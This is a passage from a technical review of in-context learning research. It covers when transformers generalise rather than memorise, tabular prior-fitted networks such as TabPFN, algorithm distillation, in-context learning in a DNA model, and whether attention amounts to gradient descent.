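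- Raising the input dimension from 8 to 16 and then 32 raised the threshold from roughly $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension, so a merely proportional increase is surprisingly small.

Larger networks may not generalise better by default. A larger network can store more tasks, so it may need to train on more of them before it stops relying on the ones it has stored.

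### How new the new tasks are

The tasks that Raventós and colleagues call "fundamentally new" are other linear rules, drawn from the same bell curve as the training tasks, with the same kinds of inputs and noise. The network cannot solve them by looking up the closest training task. By a rough calculation, the vector for a typical new task differs from the nearest of 32,768 training vectors by about a third of its length. Ridge regression is the best possible method for the whole family, so the network only needs to learn that one method. The experiment is strong evidence that a network can learn new tasks within one family, but it does not test whether the network can learn other kinds of tasks.

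Results are much worse on function families outside the training data. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained 12-layer transformers on mixtures of function families. One mixture combined linear functions that use all 20 inputs with linear functions that use only 2. After 16 demonstrations, the network trained on both did about as well on each as a network trained on that kind alone, so it could identify the family from the prompt. A network trained on only one of the two did badly on the other, even though both are linear.

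On functions with 3 to 7 non-zero coefficients, the mixed network's answers fell between those of the two specialists, which might suggest that a network can blend the families it was trained on. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this by training a network on straight lines and cosine waves in one variable, then giving it weighted sums of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but when both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and did not even follow the demonstrations. A network trained only on lines responded more sensibly, drawing roughly the best-fitting line.

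Such prompts never occur in training, so the Bayesian account doesn't predict any particular answer to them. The architecture and the training procedure didn't give the network a useful tendency to combine rules either.

Yadlowsky and colleagues found that the same networks still predicted well for waves whose frequencies were fairly rare in training, but the predictions broke down as the frequencies became so rare that they were effectively absent. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of a billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

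Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came to a similar view in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, based on experiments with a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions. When given an unfamiliar function, the model behaved as if it had chosen a function of a familiar type and fitted it to the demonstrations by gradient descent. Such a model can look quite general as long as some familiar function is close to the new one. The transfer from two-layer neural networks to linear functions in Garg and colleagues' experiment fits this description.

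Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried to make their experiment more like language by converting the numbers into tokens, but could not get that version of the network to train.

### Training on part of the task space

The sum of a line and a wave is a different kind of function from either one. An easier test uses one kind of task throughout but leaves a region of those tasks out of training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, did this for linear regression with 10-dimensional inputs. All their coefficient vectors had length 1, so each task was a point on a sphere. They trained each network only on tasks within some angle of a fixed pole, then tested it on tasks from the whole sphere, with 50 examples per prompt.

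Networks trained on a cap of less than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, at least 55° from any training task. The threshold stayed near 120° for networks with two, three or ten layers and for other input dimensions, but rose to about 135° when the answers were noisy. Similar transitions appeared in classification and in a simple nonlinear problem, though not always at the same angle.

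On the excluded tasks, these networks outperform the Bayesian predictor for their own training distribution. That predictor can never return a coefficient vector from outside the cap, so at best it returns one at the edge. A network can avoid this limit only if it fits its training distribution imperfectly, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiment.

In ten dimensions, though, a 120° cap covers almost all of the sphere (about 94%), while a 90° cap, which covers exactly half, was not enough. The result is more impressive in three dimensions, where a 120° cap leaves out a quarter of the sphere and the threshold was still in about the same place.

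Within a small cap, the specialised networks beat least squares when there were few demonstrations, because training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. The general networks performed like least squares, except that their error did not drop to exactly zero after ten noiseless demonstrations.

Goddard and colleagues also varied both the angle of the cap and the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, across 480 networks. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even within their cap. Networks trained on many tasks from a small cap learned new tasks only inside that cap. To succeed over the whole sphere, a network needed both a wide cap and enough training tasks to fill it. The number of training tasks is therefore a poor measure of diversity when the tasks are all similar.

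A large angle also cannot make up for some gaps in the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on test tasks that were all at right angles to the training tasks. A simple example suggests why. If every training rule ignores the third input, a network does best in training by ignoring it too, so it does not learn to use that input for a new rule that depends on it alone.

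Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, study a single layer of linear attention on tasks whose coefficients can vary more in some directions than in others. They derive an exact formula for its error in the limit of large problems, and one part of that error depends on how well the training and test tasks match.

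A simpler measure gives the idea. For each direction, divide the variance of the test coefficients by the variance of the training coefficients, then average the results. Say the training variances are 1.6 and 0.4 in two directions:

| Test variances | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| 1.6 and 0.4 (same as training) | 1.0 |
| 0.4 and 1.6 (swapped) | 2.1 |
| 2 and 0 (all in the strong direction) | 0.6 |
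| 0 and 2 (all in the weak direction) | 2.5 |

A higher number means a worse match. The exact measure adjusts for the layer learning the training variances from a limited number of tasks, through noisy prompts of limited length. Letey and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with softmax and MLPs and ranked various test distributions by this measure. The ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking by the transformer's errors. The simple ratio did nearly as well, at 0.96, so the evidence for the general idea of matching is stronger than the evidence for this exact version of it.

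Counterintuitively, adding training tasks can raise the error when they match the test tasks poorly, though it lowers the error when the match is good. It can also be better to train on a different distribution of tasks from the one the network will face in use. When training tasks are few, concentrating them in the directions that matter most can work better than distributing them like the test tasks. This benefit weakens once there are enough tasks for the layer to learn the remaining directions properly.

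### Data that reward reading the prompt

A network learns to use demonstrations only if its training data make them useful. According to Raventós and colleagues, Chan and colleagues identified two properties of data that do this in a toy setting in 2022, burstiness and a large number of rare classes. Data are bursty if an item that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon, as a person's name does in a news story, which makes the recent context informative. Rare classes are hard to memorise because the network sees few examples of each.

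But networks trained on bursty data can usually memorise the labels too, and then in-context learning can fade. *The transient nature of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (2023) reported that it sometimes disappears if training goes on long enough. Largely the same researchers looked for the cause in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). They trained a two-layer network without MLPs on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each prompt contained two labelled images and an unlabelled one, which always showed the same character as one of the labelled images. Each character kept its label throughout training, so the network could either copy the right label from the prompt or memorise all the labels.

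To find out whether the network was learning from the prompt or relying on memory, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels. Suppose character A had label 24 in training and B had 25. The test prompt labels A as 25 and B as 24, then asks for the label of another A. A network that learns from the prompt will answer 25, and one that relies on memory will answer 24. Early in training, the answers mostly followed the prompt. Later the two strategies were about equally strong, and by the end the network almost always gave the label from training.

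Even then, the network still needed the prompt. Its accuracy was barely above chance when the right label was missing from the prompt, but 98.7% when the right label was present and attached to the wrong character. The network had ended up taking candidate labels from the prompt and using its memory to choose between them.

This hybrid strategy also helps explain why in-context learning appeared. In both strategies, the second layer finds a label in the prompt and copies it to the output. The researchers saved versions of the network at various points in training and replaced each one's second layer with the one from the end of training. This hardly changed the behaviour of versions saved after the first sharp improvement, so the later switch must have happened in the first layer. As the hybrid strategy slowly developed, it helped build the second layer, so in-context learning could use it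 sooner.

Whether in-context learning survives long training depends on details of the data. When Singh and colleagues matched the demonstration image to the query image, the network no longer drifted to the hybrid strategy, and in-context learning persisted.

### Loss against complexity

Raventós and colleagues' four-layer regression network had shown a similar rise and fall. When trained on a short list of tasks, it first moved towards ridge regression and then towards the memorising predictor. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to predict when such a switch happens. They explain it as a trade-off between training loss and complexity. The memorising predictor has the lower training loss but is more complex because it has to store every task, while the generalising predictor is a short procedure that works for any list. Training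 tends to produce simple solutions first and replace them as evidence for better-fitting ones accumulates.

They express this as a bet between the two predictors. After $t$ training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta K$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much higher the generalising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K$ measures how much more complex the memorising predictor is. The power $1-\alpha$ makes evidence accumulate more and more slowly, just as losses fall more and more slowly in training. The network's forecast should be a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorising predictor.

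Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$t^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\, \Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

A longer list of tasks delays the switch because it makes the memorising predictor more complex and narrows the loss gap, since a denser list more closely resembles the full distribution. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling $\Delta K$ would make the switch come four times later, and halving $\Delta L$ as well would make it sixteen times later. A moderate increase in the number of tasks could therefore delay the switch past the end of any practical training run.

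Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and an urn problem, in which the network is given a series of coloured balls and must predict the next one. They estimated each predictor's complexity as the size of the smallest file they could get by compressing its code and data with standard software. They fitted three parameters, $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and an exponent inside $\Delta K$, to some of the training conditions and used the formula to predict the rest. For regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs, and it did about as well on the other problems.

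An average of two reference predictors with an adjustable weight was likely to fit well because the networks' outputs mostly lie between the two. The more persuasive result is that three fitted numbers were enough to predict the switch correctly across many list lengths and training times, including ones not used for the fit. However, compressed file size is a crude measure of how hard something is for a transformer to learn. The fit also covers only prompts from the training tasks, and the ability to learn new tasks is more interesting.

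The formula also fits the effect of network size. Networks with wider MLPs memorised more readily, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell as width grew. Raventós and colleagues similarly had to use longer lists before their larger networks stopped memorising.

Raventós and colleagues report that above the threshold, networks only get closer to ridge regression, but in the urn problem, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. If that drift holds generally, the threshold is not a real boundary, and networks above it keep the general solution only because training ends too soon. Raventós and colleagues had tried to rule this out by training small networks four times longer, to 2 million steps, and those with lists above the threshold kept approaching ridge regression. They concede that this run was still finite and used a shrinking learning rate, so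 it cannot exclude a later reversal.

They also use the word "Bayesian" differently, though this doesn't imply any disagreement about the networks' predictions. Raventós and colleagues call the general solution non-Bayesian because its predictions differ from the posterior predictive for the list of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues call it Bayesian because it is optimal for the distribution those tasks were drawn from, and because preferring it early in training is rational for a learner that favours simple solutions.

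### Separate circuits and a second threshold

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to settle the disagreement about the threshold. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, in which a fixed table gives the probability of each next state from the current one. A network can memorise by working out which training chain produced the sequence and looking up its table. It can also generalise by counting which states have followed the current one earlier in the sequence. If state 3 has appeared three times, followed twice by 7 and once by 2, then 7 is a good guess for what follows the next 3, whichever chain produced the sequence.

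The researchers traced which connections the network needed for each strategy and found two different circuits. The generalising circuit uses an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and looks up what followed them. In the memorising circuit, the second attention layer averages information about all neighbouring pairs of states into a single vector, which identifies the chain. The last MLP uses this vector and the current state to retrieve the right probabilities. When the researchers replaced one chain's vector with another's, the network's predictions followed the second chain's table, which is good evidence that the network uses the vector to select a table.

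The two circuits lead to two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below about 94 chains, the network memorised and never formed the generalising circuit. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, it generalised for a while and then memorised. Above that, it appears to keep generalising.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between a generalising circuit and memorisation. Whichever becomes useful first gets most of the further training. The generalising circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. They tested this explanation with two changes, and both raised the threshold as predicted. Slowing down learning in the generalising circuit, without changing what it could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the network the identity of the chain it was processing,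 raised the threshold about tenfold.

They attribute the upper threshold to capacity. A network of a given size can store and retrieve only a limited number of tables, and beyond that number memorising no longer helps, however long training lasts. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that retrieves the tables cut the limit by a factor of ten.

If this is right, both earlier groups could be describing real behaviour, since the general solution would be temporary between the two thresholds and permanent above the upper one. No training run can show that a solution lasts forever, so the figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how long the network generalised before it began to memorise. This time grew roughly as $1/(7000-K)^2$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so going from 3,500 chains to 5,250 would make it about four times as long. A separate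 estimate, from the share of chains the network memorised, gave about 5,000. The two estimates are close enough to make a limit plausible for the one small architecture and one kind of problem tested.

In the stripped-down model, if there were enough training chains and the vector was long enough to hold a whole table (about 100 numbers for ten states), the memorising circuit learned to infer the table from the sequence itself and worked on new chains without an induction head. Finding a vector inside a network that identifies the task therefore doesn't show that the network can only recognise tasks it has stored.

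## Can a transformer be trained to learn across many domains?

Transformers can learn across fairly different domains in context if researchers train them for it, and the best of them now compete with standard software for making predictions from tables. The regression networks described above failed on functions outside the families they were trained on, so a transformer needs more varied training to learn across more domains. Researchers have trained transformers on scrambled images, artificial tables, the output of random programs and the records of other learning algorithms. Much of the resulting generality comes from the choice of training data.

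### Scrambled images

Kirsch and colleagues needed thousands of tasks but had only a handful of labelled image collections, so they made new tasks by scrambling a collection such as MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. For each task, they drew a random matrix and a random reordering of the ten labels and applied both to the whole collection. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, 1) would turn a two-pixel image with brightness values (0.9, 0.1) into (0.8, 1.9), and the reordering might relabel every 3 as a 7. Scrambled images of the same digit still resemble each other, but on a new task the network can't tell an image's new label from the image alone, so it has to learn the labels from the task's examples.

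Each prompt contained 100 images, and the transformer predicted each label from the images and labels before it. The researchers measured how much accuracy rose from the first prediction to the last. With few training tasks, accuracy did not rise within the prompt (memorisation). With more tasks, it rose, but only on tasks seen in training (task identification). With at least 8,192 training tasks, it also rose on newly scrambled digits and even on scrambled pictures of clothing. Near this transition, training runs with different random starts either memorised or generalised, with almost none in between.

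Training on many tasks can also stall. With 65,536 tasks, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. When Kirsch and colleagues used the same label order for part of each batch, the delay disappeared, apparently because the network could memorise that order first. They suspect that natural language contains similarly easy sub-tasks.

To test transfer, they trained networks on scrambled digits only and measured accuracy on the 100th image of a prompt, where guessing would score 10%:

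| Test images | Transformer | Gradient descent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 70% | 25% |
| Clothing | 62% | 51% | 28% |
| Japanese characters | 53% | 38% | 18% |
| Colour photographs | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| House numbers | 15% | 10% | 11% |

The gradient descent column is a weak baseline, since the best version the researchers found was a linear classifier that used each example once. Still, the transformer clearly learned to classify clothing and characters that were not in its training data. It also scored 100% on random images with random labels, but that data set had only ten images, so after 99 examples the network only had to remember them.

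These networks pass the tests of improvement and novelty, but breadth is harder to judge because all the test sets contain small images in ten classes. Scrambling makes the sets even more alike by destroying the arrangement of the pixels. This helps one learner work on all of them, but it discards the information that matters most for photographs. When Kirsch and colleagues replaced the raw pixels with features from a network already trained on a large photograph collection, accuracy on colour photographs rose to about 45%. Most of that gain came from the other network's training on photographs.

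The researchers also supplied much of the invariance. They used random matrices to train the transformer not to depend on particular pixel positions, and they standardised the brightness of each data set beforehand. VSML, an earlier network with suitable symmetries built into its architecture, did better than the transformer on all five image sets. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* gets diversity differently, by training on several smaller data sets from different domains.

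### Artificial tables

The most practical success of this approach is TabPFN, a transformer that predicts a missing column of a table from the other columns. It is a prior-fitted network, which means that its designers wrote a program for generating artificial data sets and trained the network on the results. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe how the program makes each table:

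1. It picks general settings, such as the numbers of rows and columns.
2. It draws a random causal graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows from causes to effects, with no loops.
3. It gives the arrows random functions, including small neural networks, decision trees and rules that sort values into categories, and adds noise.
4. For each row, it feeds random numbers into the nodes without causes and calculates the rest.
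5. It picks some nodes as columns and another as the target, then distorts or deletes some of the values.

For example, node A might cause B, and both might cause C. If A is 1.2, B could be A² plus noise of 0.1, which gives 1.54, and C could be 1 because A + B exceeds 2. The program might then give the network A and C as inputs and make B the target, so the network also has to infer causes from effects.

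In training, the network sees the targets of some rows and predicts the targets of the rest. By the Bayesian argument given earlier, perfect training would make it average over all the causal models the program can produce, which nobody can calculate directly. Hollmann and colleagues trained the network on about 100 million tables, which took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

After that, the weights stay fixed. A hospital with 500 past patients and one new patient could give TabPFN all 501 rows, with the new patient's outcome left blank, and get a probability for each outcome in a single forward pass. Conventional software would first fit a model to the 500 patients and then apply it to the new one, but TabPFN does both in the same pass. It has a vector for every cell of the table and applies attention first along the rows and then down the columns. Rows with unknown outcomes receive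 information only from rows with known outcomes, so the network can process the known rows once and save the result for later predictions.

Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with other methods on 29 real classification data sets and 28 regression data sets. None had more than 10,000 rows or 500 columns. One competitor was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and another was AutoGluon, which combines and tunes many kinds of model. The scores below run from 0 for the worst method on a data set to 1 for the best:

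| Method | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| CatBoost, tuned for up to 4 hours | 0.822 | 0.875 |

TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds for classification and 4.8 for regression. It also beat AutoGluon (0.914) at classification, but needed an ensemble and five minutes of tuning to beat it at regression. The scoring scale can make small differences in accuracy look large, and CatBoost still won on some data sets. Once fitted, CatBoost also predicts much faster, taking 0.0002 seconds for one prediction on a table with 10,000 rows and 10 columns, compared with 0.2 seconds for TabPFN.

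### Larger tables and a revised prior

*TabPFN-3* (2026) credits this second version of TabPFN with being the first network of its kind to beat tuned tree methods on standard benchmarks. Later versions handle much larger tables, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's report on the version released in September 2026:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
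| TabPFN-v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN-v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

These are recommended limits, and sources differ on some of them. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists 50,000 rows for TabPFN-2.5 and only 200 columns for TabPFN-3.

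Prior Labs reports that its TabPFN-3.5 family ranks first on seven benchmarks. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still do better on very large tables, and when predicting for later periods or for groups missing from the known rows, such as a new hospital. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, however, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these ensembles on both kinds of prediction.

Other comparisons are less favourable to these networks. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on four medical data sets and lower on four others. It lost most clearly on two collections of intensive-care records, scoring 0.792 to XGBoost's 0.819 on one and 0.759 to 0.792 on the other. Another clinical comparison, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, reached the conclusion stated in its title. Both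 results are compatible with the 2025 paper, which covered smaller tables and also found some data sets where tree-based models did better. But a hospital shouldn't assume from a leaderboard that TabPFN will do better on its own records.

TabPFN does well on tables it has not seen before. The 2025 version was trained only on artificial tables, so it cannot have memorised the test data, which cover many subjects. Its design also gives it some invariance. It standardises every column, so multiplying a column by ten changes nothing, whereas rescaling made Garg and colleagues' regression network much less accurate. TabPFN-3.5 also receives each value's rank within its column, and taking logarithms of the values leaves those ranks unchanged.

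But the designers know what real tables look like, and they put that knowledge into the prior. Hollmann and colleagues chose the prior's settings to cover situations they expected in practice, including useless columns and missing values. Earlier versions did poorly on benchmarks with wide tables, grouped data and columns with many categories, so Prior Labs adjusted the prior towards such tables for TabPFN-3.5 and also changed the architecture. People therefore still do some of the learning between versions, even though the network learns each new table by itself.

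### Random programs

A prior over causal models leaves out many patterns, such as the digits of a long calculation. The broadest conceivable prior would cover everything a computer can generate. Solomonoff induction, a theory from the 1960s, uses such a prior and favours short programs. The probability that a sequence starts with $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x*$ means any output beginning with $x$. If a 10-bit and a 20-bit program both fit the data so far but disagree about the next symbol, the shorter one gets $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as much weight. For any source that a program of $K$ bits can describe, the forecasts' expected squared errors add up to at most $K \ln 2$, however long the sequence. No computer can evaluate the formula exactly, because there are infinitely many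 programs and some never stop.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. With unlimited data, programs and network size, this training would lead to Solomonoff's forecasts.

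In practice, training transformers on random programs slightly improved their accuracy on 15 other algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The gain is evidence of breadth, since these tasks were not in the training data, but it is small for such a wide prior. An algorithm for reversing strings should also work on longer strings, yet transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, in every experiment, including those that trained them directly on the algorithmic tasks.

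Even a universal prior depends on choices, such as the programming language, which affects program lengths. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues changed how they sampled programs and got 137 times as many interesting ones. They prove that the adjusted prior remains universal, but the proof applies to unlimited data, and a network trained on a finite sample still learns mostly from the programs that come up often. They also note that their programs may not resemble the tasks people care about. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical critique, goes further and argues that no learning method, Bayesian or otherwise, is universal.

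Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that slightly imperfect training can leave a network with large errors on particular tasks. If the network's total log loss is $\eta$ bits above the minimum, this adds only on the order of $\eta$ to its total squared prediction error, averaged over tasks in proportion to their prior probability. On a single task with prior probability $w$, however, it can add an error of order $\eta/w$. For example, a 20-bit program has a prior probability of about one in a million, so if $\eta$ is 0.01, the added error could be around 10,000. The exact predictor's total squared error on that task would be at most about 14.

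The proof uses a predictor that starts guessing at random after a certain rare opening. Training hardly ever produces that opening, so the fault barely raises the training loss, but on a task that always begins this way, the predictor always ends up guessing. This is a worst case, and trained networks need not contain such faults. Still, it fits Yadlowsky and colleagues' finding that their networks did poorly on waves that were extremely rare in training. A prior that gives every computable task some probability does not guarantee that the network will learn the rare ones.

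### Learning from rewards

In the systems described so far, the prompt contains the right answers. A reinforcement learning agent instead receives rewards for the actions it tries, so it also has to decide what to try. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) introduced a way to train a transformer that can do this while its weights stay fixed after training. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm first learns many separate tasks, and the researchers record everything it does, from its first clumsy attempts until it becomes skilled. They then train the transformer to predict the next action in these records.

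For example, an agent might have to find a hidden goal on a grid. It wanders at first, but after hundreds of attempts it goes straight to the goal. To predict the agent's actions throughout this process, the network has to infer from earlier attempts how much the agent has learned and how it will improve next. Records of expert behaviour alone wouldn't teach this, because they contain no improvement. On a new grid, the network chooses the actions itself, and its prompt fills with its own attempts and rewards.

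The 2022 paper reports that the network improved at new tasks in this way and needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. Thinning out the records may contribute to such gains, because each step then shows more improvement. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) states that overly sparse records make learning unstable, while overly dense ones require more computation and can slow learning.

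The imitated algorithm acts as the designed prior here, since the network learns to explore by copying it. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) describe algorithm distillation's ability to generalise to unseen tasks as limited, even after others extended it to several domains. They trained an agent on hundreds of varied tasks using a related method based on posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a task from the Bayesian posterior and acts as if that task were the real one. Their agent did clearly better on held-out tasks.

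### Memory instead of attention

Networks without attention can also learn in context if they have enough memory. In the image experiments, the LSTM did far worse than the transformer, but it also had far less memory. It carried a hidden state of 256 numbers from one example to the next. A transformer of Kirsch and colleagues' default size stores 256 numbers per example as keys in each of its four layers, or about 100,000 for 100 examples, and the same number again as values.

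Kirsch and colleagues varied the state size of several kinds of network, including an LSTM modified to hold a much larger state, to separate the effect of memory from that of architecture. Networks with the same state size learned about equally well regardless of architecture, even though their numbers of weights differed greatly. This suggests that attention helps mainly by giving the network a large memory that grows with the prompt.

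Other experiments also indicate that attention isn't essential. An LSTM did better than the transformers on Xie and colleagues' artificial documents. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested networks on random sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, a problem with a known optimal method. Their largest transformer matched that method, and their largest LSTM came close. The LSTMs also did best on sequences longer than those in training. Mamba, the architecture in the 2025 work on algorithm distillation, likewise carries a compact state forward instead of using attention.

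A small state keeps computation low as the prompt grows, while the computation for attention rises with the square of the prompt's length. But it is difficult to decide what to keep in the state. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) combines the two approaches by repeatedly compressing older experience into a fixed-size memory for a transformer. This method generally matched or exceeded ordinary algorithm distillation with much shorter prompts, since many of an agent's experiences are redundant.

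These results limit what the construction of gradient descent in attention layers can explain, because an LSTM that learns in context must do so some other way. The Bayesian argument applies to LSTMs as well.

### In-context learning from DNA

All the systems above were trained in ways designed to produce a learner, except those in Xie and colleagues' language-like experiments. Evo2, a family of models with 1 to 40 billion parameters, was instead trained mainly to predict the next letter of DNA. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether Evo2 could learn rules that have nothing to do with biology.

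The researchers wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another. One rule flips every bit and then sets the first four to zero, so 01011100 becomes 00000011. In each prompt, two randomly chosen DNA letters stood for 0 and 1, and a third separated the examples. They also tested Qwen3 language models on the same rules, with random digits in place of DNA letters. The query string never appeared among the examples.

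Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. With 128 demonstrations, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% of the answers right, and the largest Qwen3 model got about 35%. Always giving the most common answer in the prompt was less accurate and didn't improve with more demonstrations, so the models must have used the inputs. Evo2 also learned from examples in its prompt to classify promoters, which are stretches of DNA that help switch genes on.

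Evo2's results are good evidence that in-context learning can arise without training on human language or purpose-built tasks. They are weaker evidence about attention, because Evo2 mixes attention layers with convolutions, which combine nearby positions. The learning was also far from general. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the output was always the same but only about 20% when it depended on all eight input bits.

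Some of the prior may come from DNA itself. Evo2 was relatively good at copying and at rules that change the whole string, but poor at shifting strings by one place. Breslow and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter shift can ruin an entire protein, so such shifts are rare in surviving genomes.

They don't conclude that Evo2 learns better than Qwen3. They ran only eight trials per rule at each number of demonstrations, and the unusual format may have favoured Evo2, which was trained on long sequences of a few repeated letters. In this format, the largest Qwen3 model copied an unseen string in only one of eight trials, even after 128 demonstrations, but the Qwen3 models learned to copy easily when the examples had arrows and line breaks between them.

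## Do language models run gradient descent on their prompts?

The evidence that ordinary language models run gradient descent on their prompts is weak. Supporters of the idea cite algebra in which attention to demonstrations looks like a change of weights. They also cite experiments in which prompting and fine-tuning alter a model's activations in similar ways. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples, and so changes its weights. But the algebra also holds for contexts that teach the model nothing, and a similar resemblance appears in networks with random weights.

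### Attention written as a weight update

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) starts from the match between gradient descent and linear attention described earlier. When a linear layer learns by gradient descent, the change in its weights acts on a new input the way linear attention does, with the error signals $e_i$ as values and the training inputs as keys.

They then apply this in reverse. Let $X'$ hold the vectors of the demonstration tokens, $X$ those of the query's own tokens, and $q$ the query vector at the last position. Without softmax, an attention head computes

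$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + W_V X' (W_K X')^\top q = (W_{\text{start}} + \Delta W)\,q$$

The first term is what the head would compute with no demonstrations. Dai and colleagues treat its matrix as starting weights and the second term's matrix as an update to them. They call the values $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients".

The reverse direction is less convincing. In the trained layer, $e_i$ measures how wrong an output was, whereas $W_V x'_i$ is the value that a language model's head computes for a token. The algebra doesn't make that value the error of any prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues choose the weights in their one-layer construction so that the values become errors, but Dai and colleagues do not show that a language model has such weights. Softmax also prevents a clean separation into two terms, because attention to the demonstrations leaves a smaller share for the query's own tokens. Dai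 and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may be more complex, so their case depends mostly on their experiments.

### How prompting compares with fine-tuning

The experiments used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text classification data sets, such as film reviews and news topics. The researchers either put up to 32 demonstrations in a model's prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations. To keep the two procedures comparable, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and took one gradient step per demonstration, in prompt order.

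They compared the results in four ways:

| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also makes | 86% | 89% | none |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention weights on the query's tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstrations | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

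The similarities in the second and third rows are cosines, which equal 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

The overlap in the first row would probably be large whatever the mechanism, because prompting corrects most of the model's mistakes. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time without demonstrations and 92.7% with them, so prompting must have corrected at least three quarters of its mistakes. Fine-tuning reached only 73.9% on the same reviews. Averaged over the six data sets, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from about 55% to 64%, while prompting raised it above 75%. The two procedures could still have something in common, but their results differ too much for them to be interchangeable.

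Dai and colleagues also modified attention by analogy with momentum, an optimisation technique that averages past gradients. They trained a 350-million-parameter model whose attention adds a running average of past values. Its average accuracy on six tasks was 54.7%, compared with 51.9% for an ordinary model. They take this as support for their account. But the change also gives recent tokens more weight, which they note helps language models in general.

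### Random changes and untrained networks

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without demonstrations. This can make unrelated changes look similar.

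Let $z$ be the output without demonstrations, and let $r$ and $r'$ be two random changes at right angles to $z$ and to each other. If each has a squared length of $3\lVert z\rVert^2$, then $z+r$ and $z+r'$ are both twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the measured changes are

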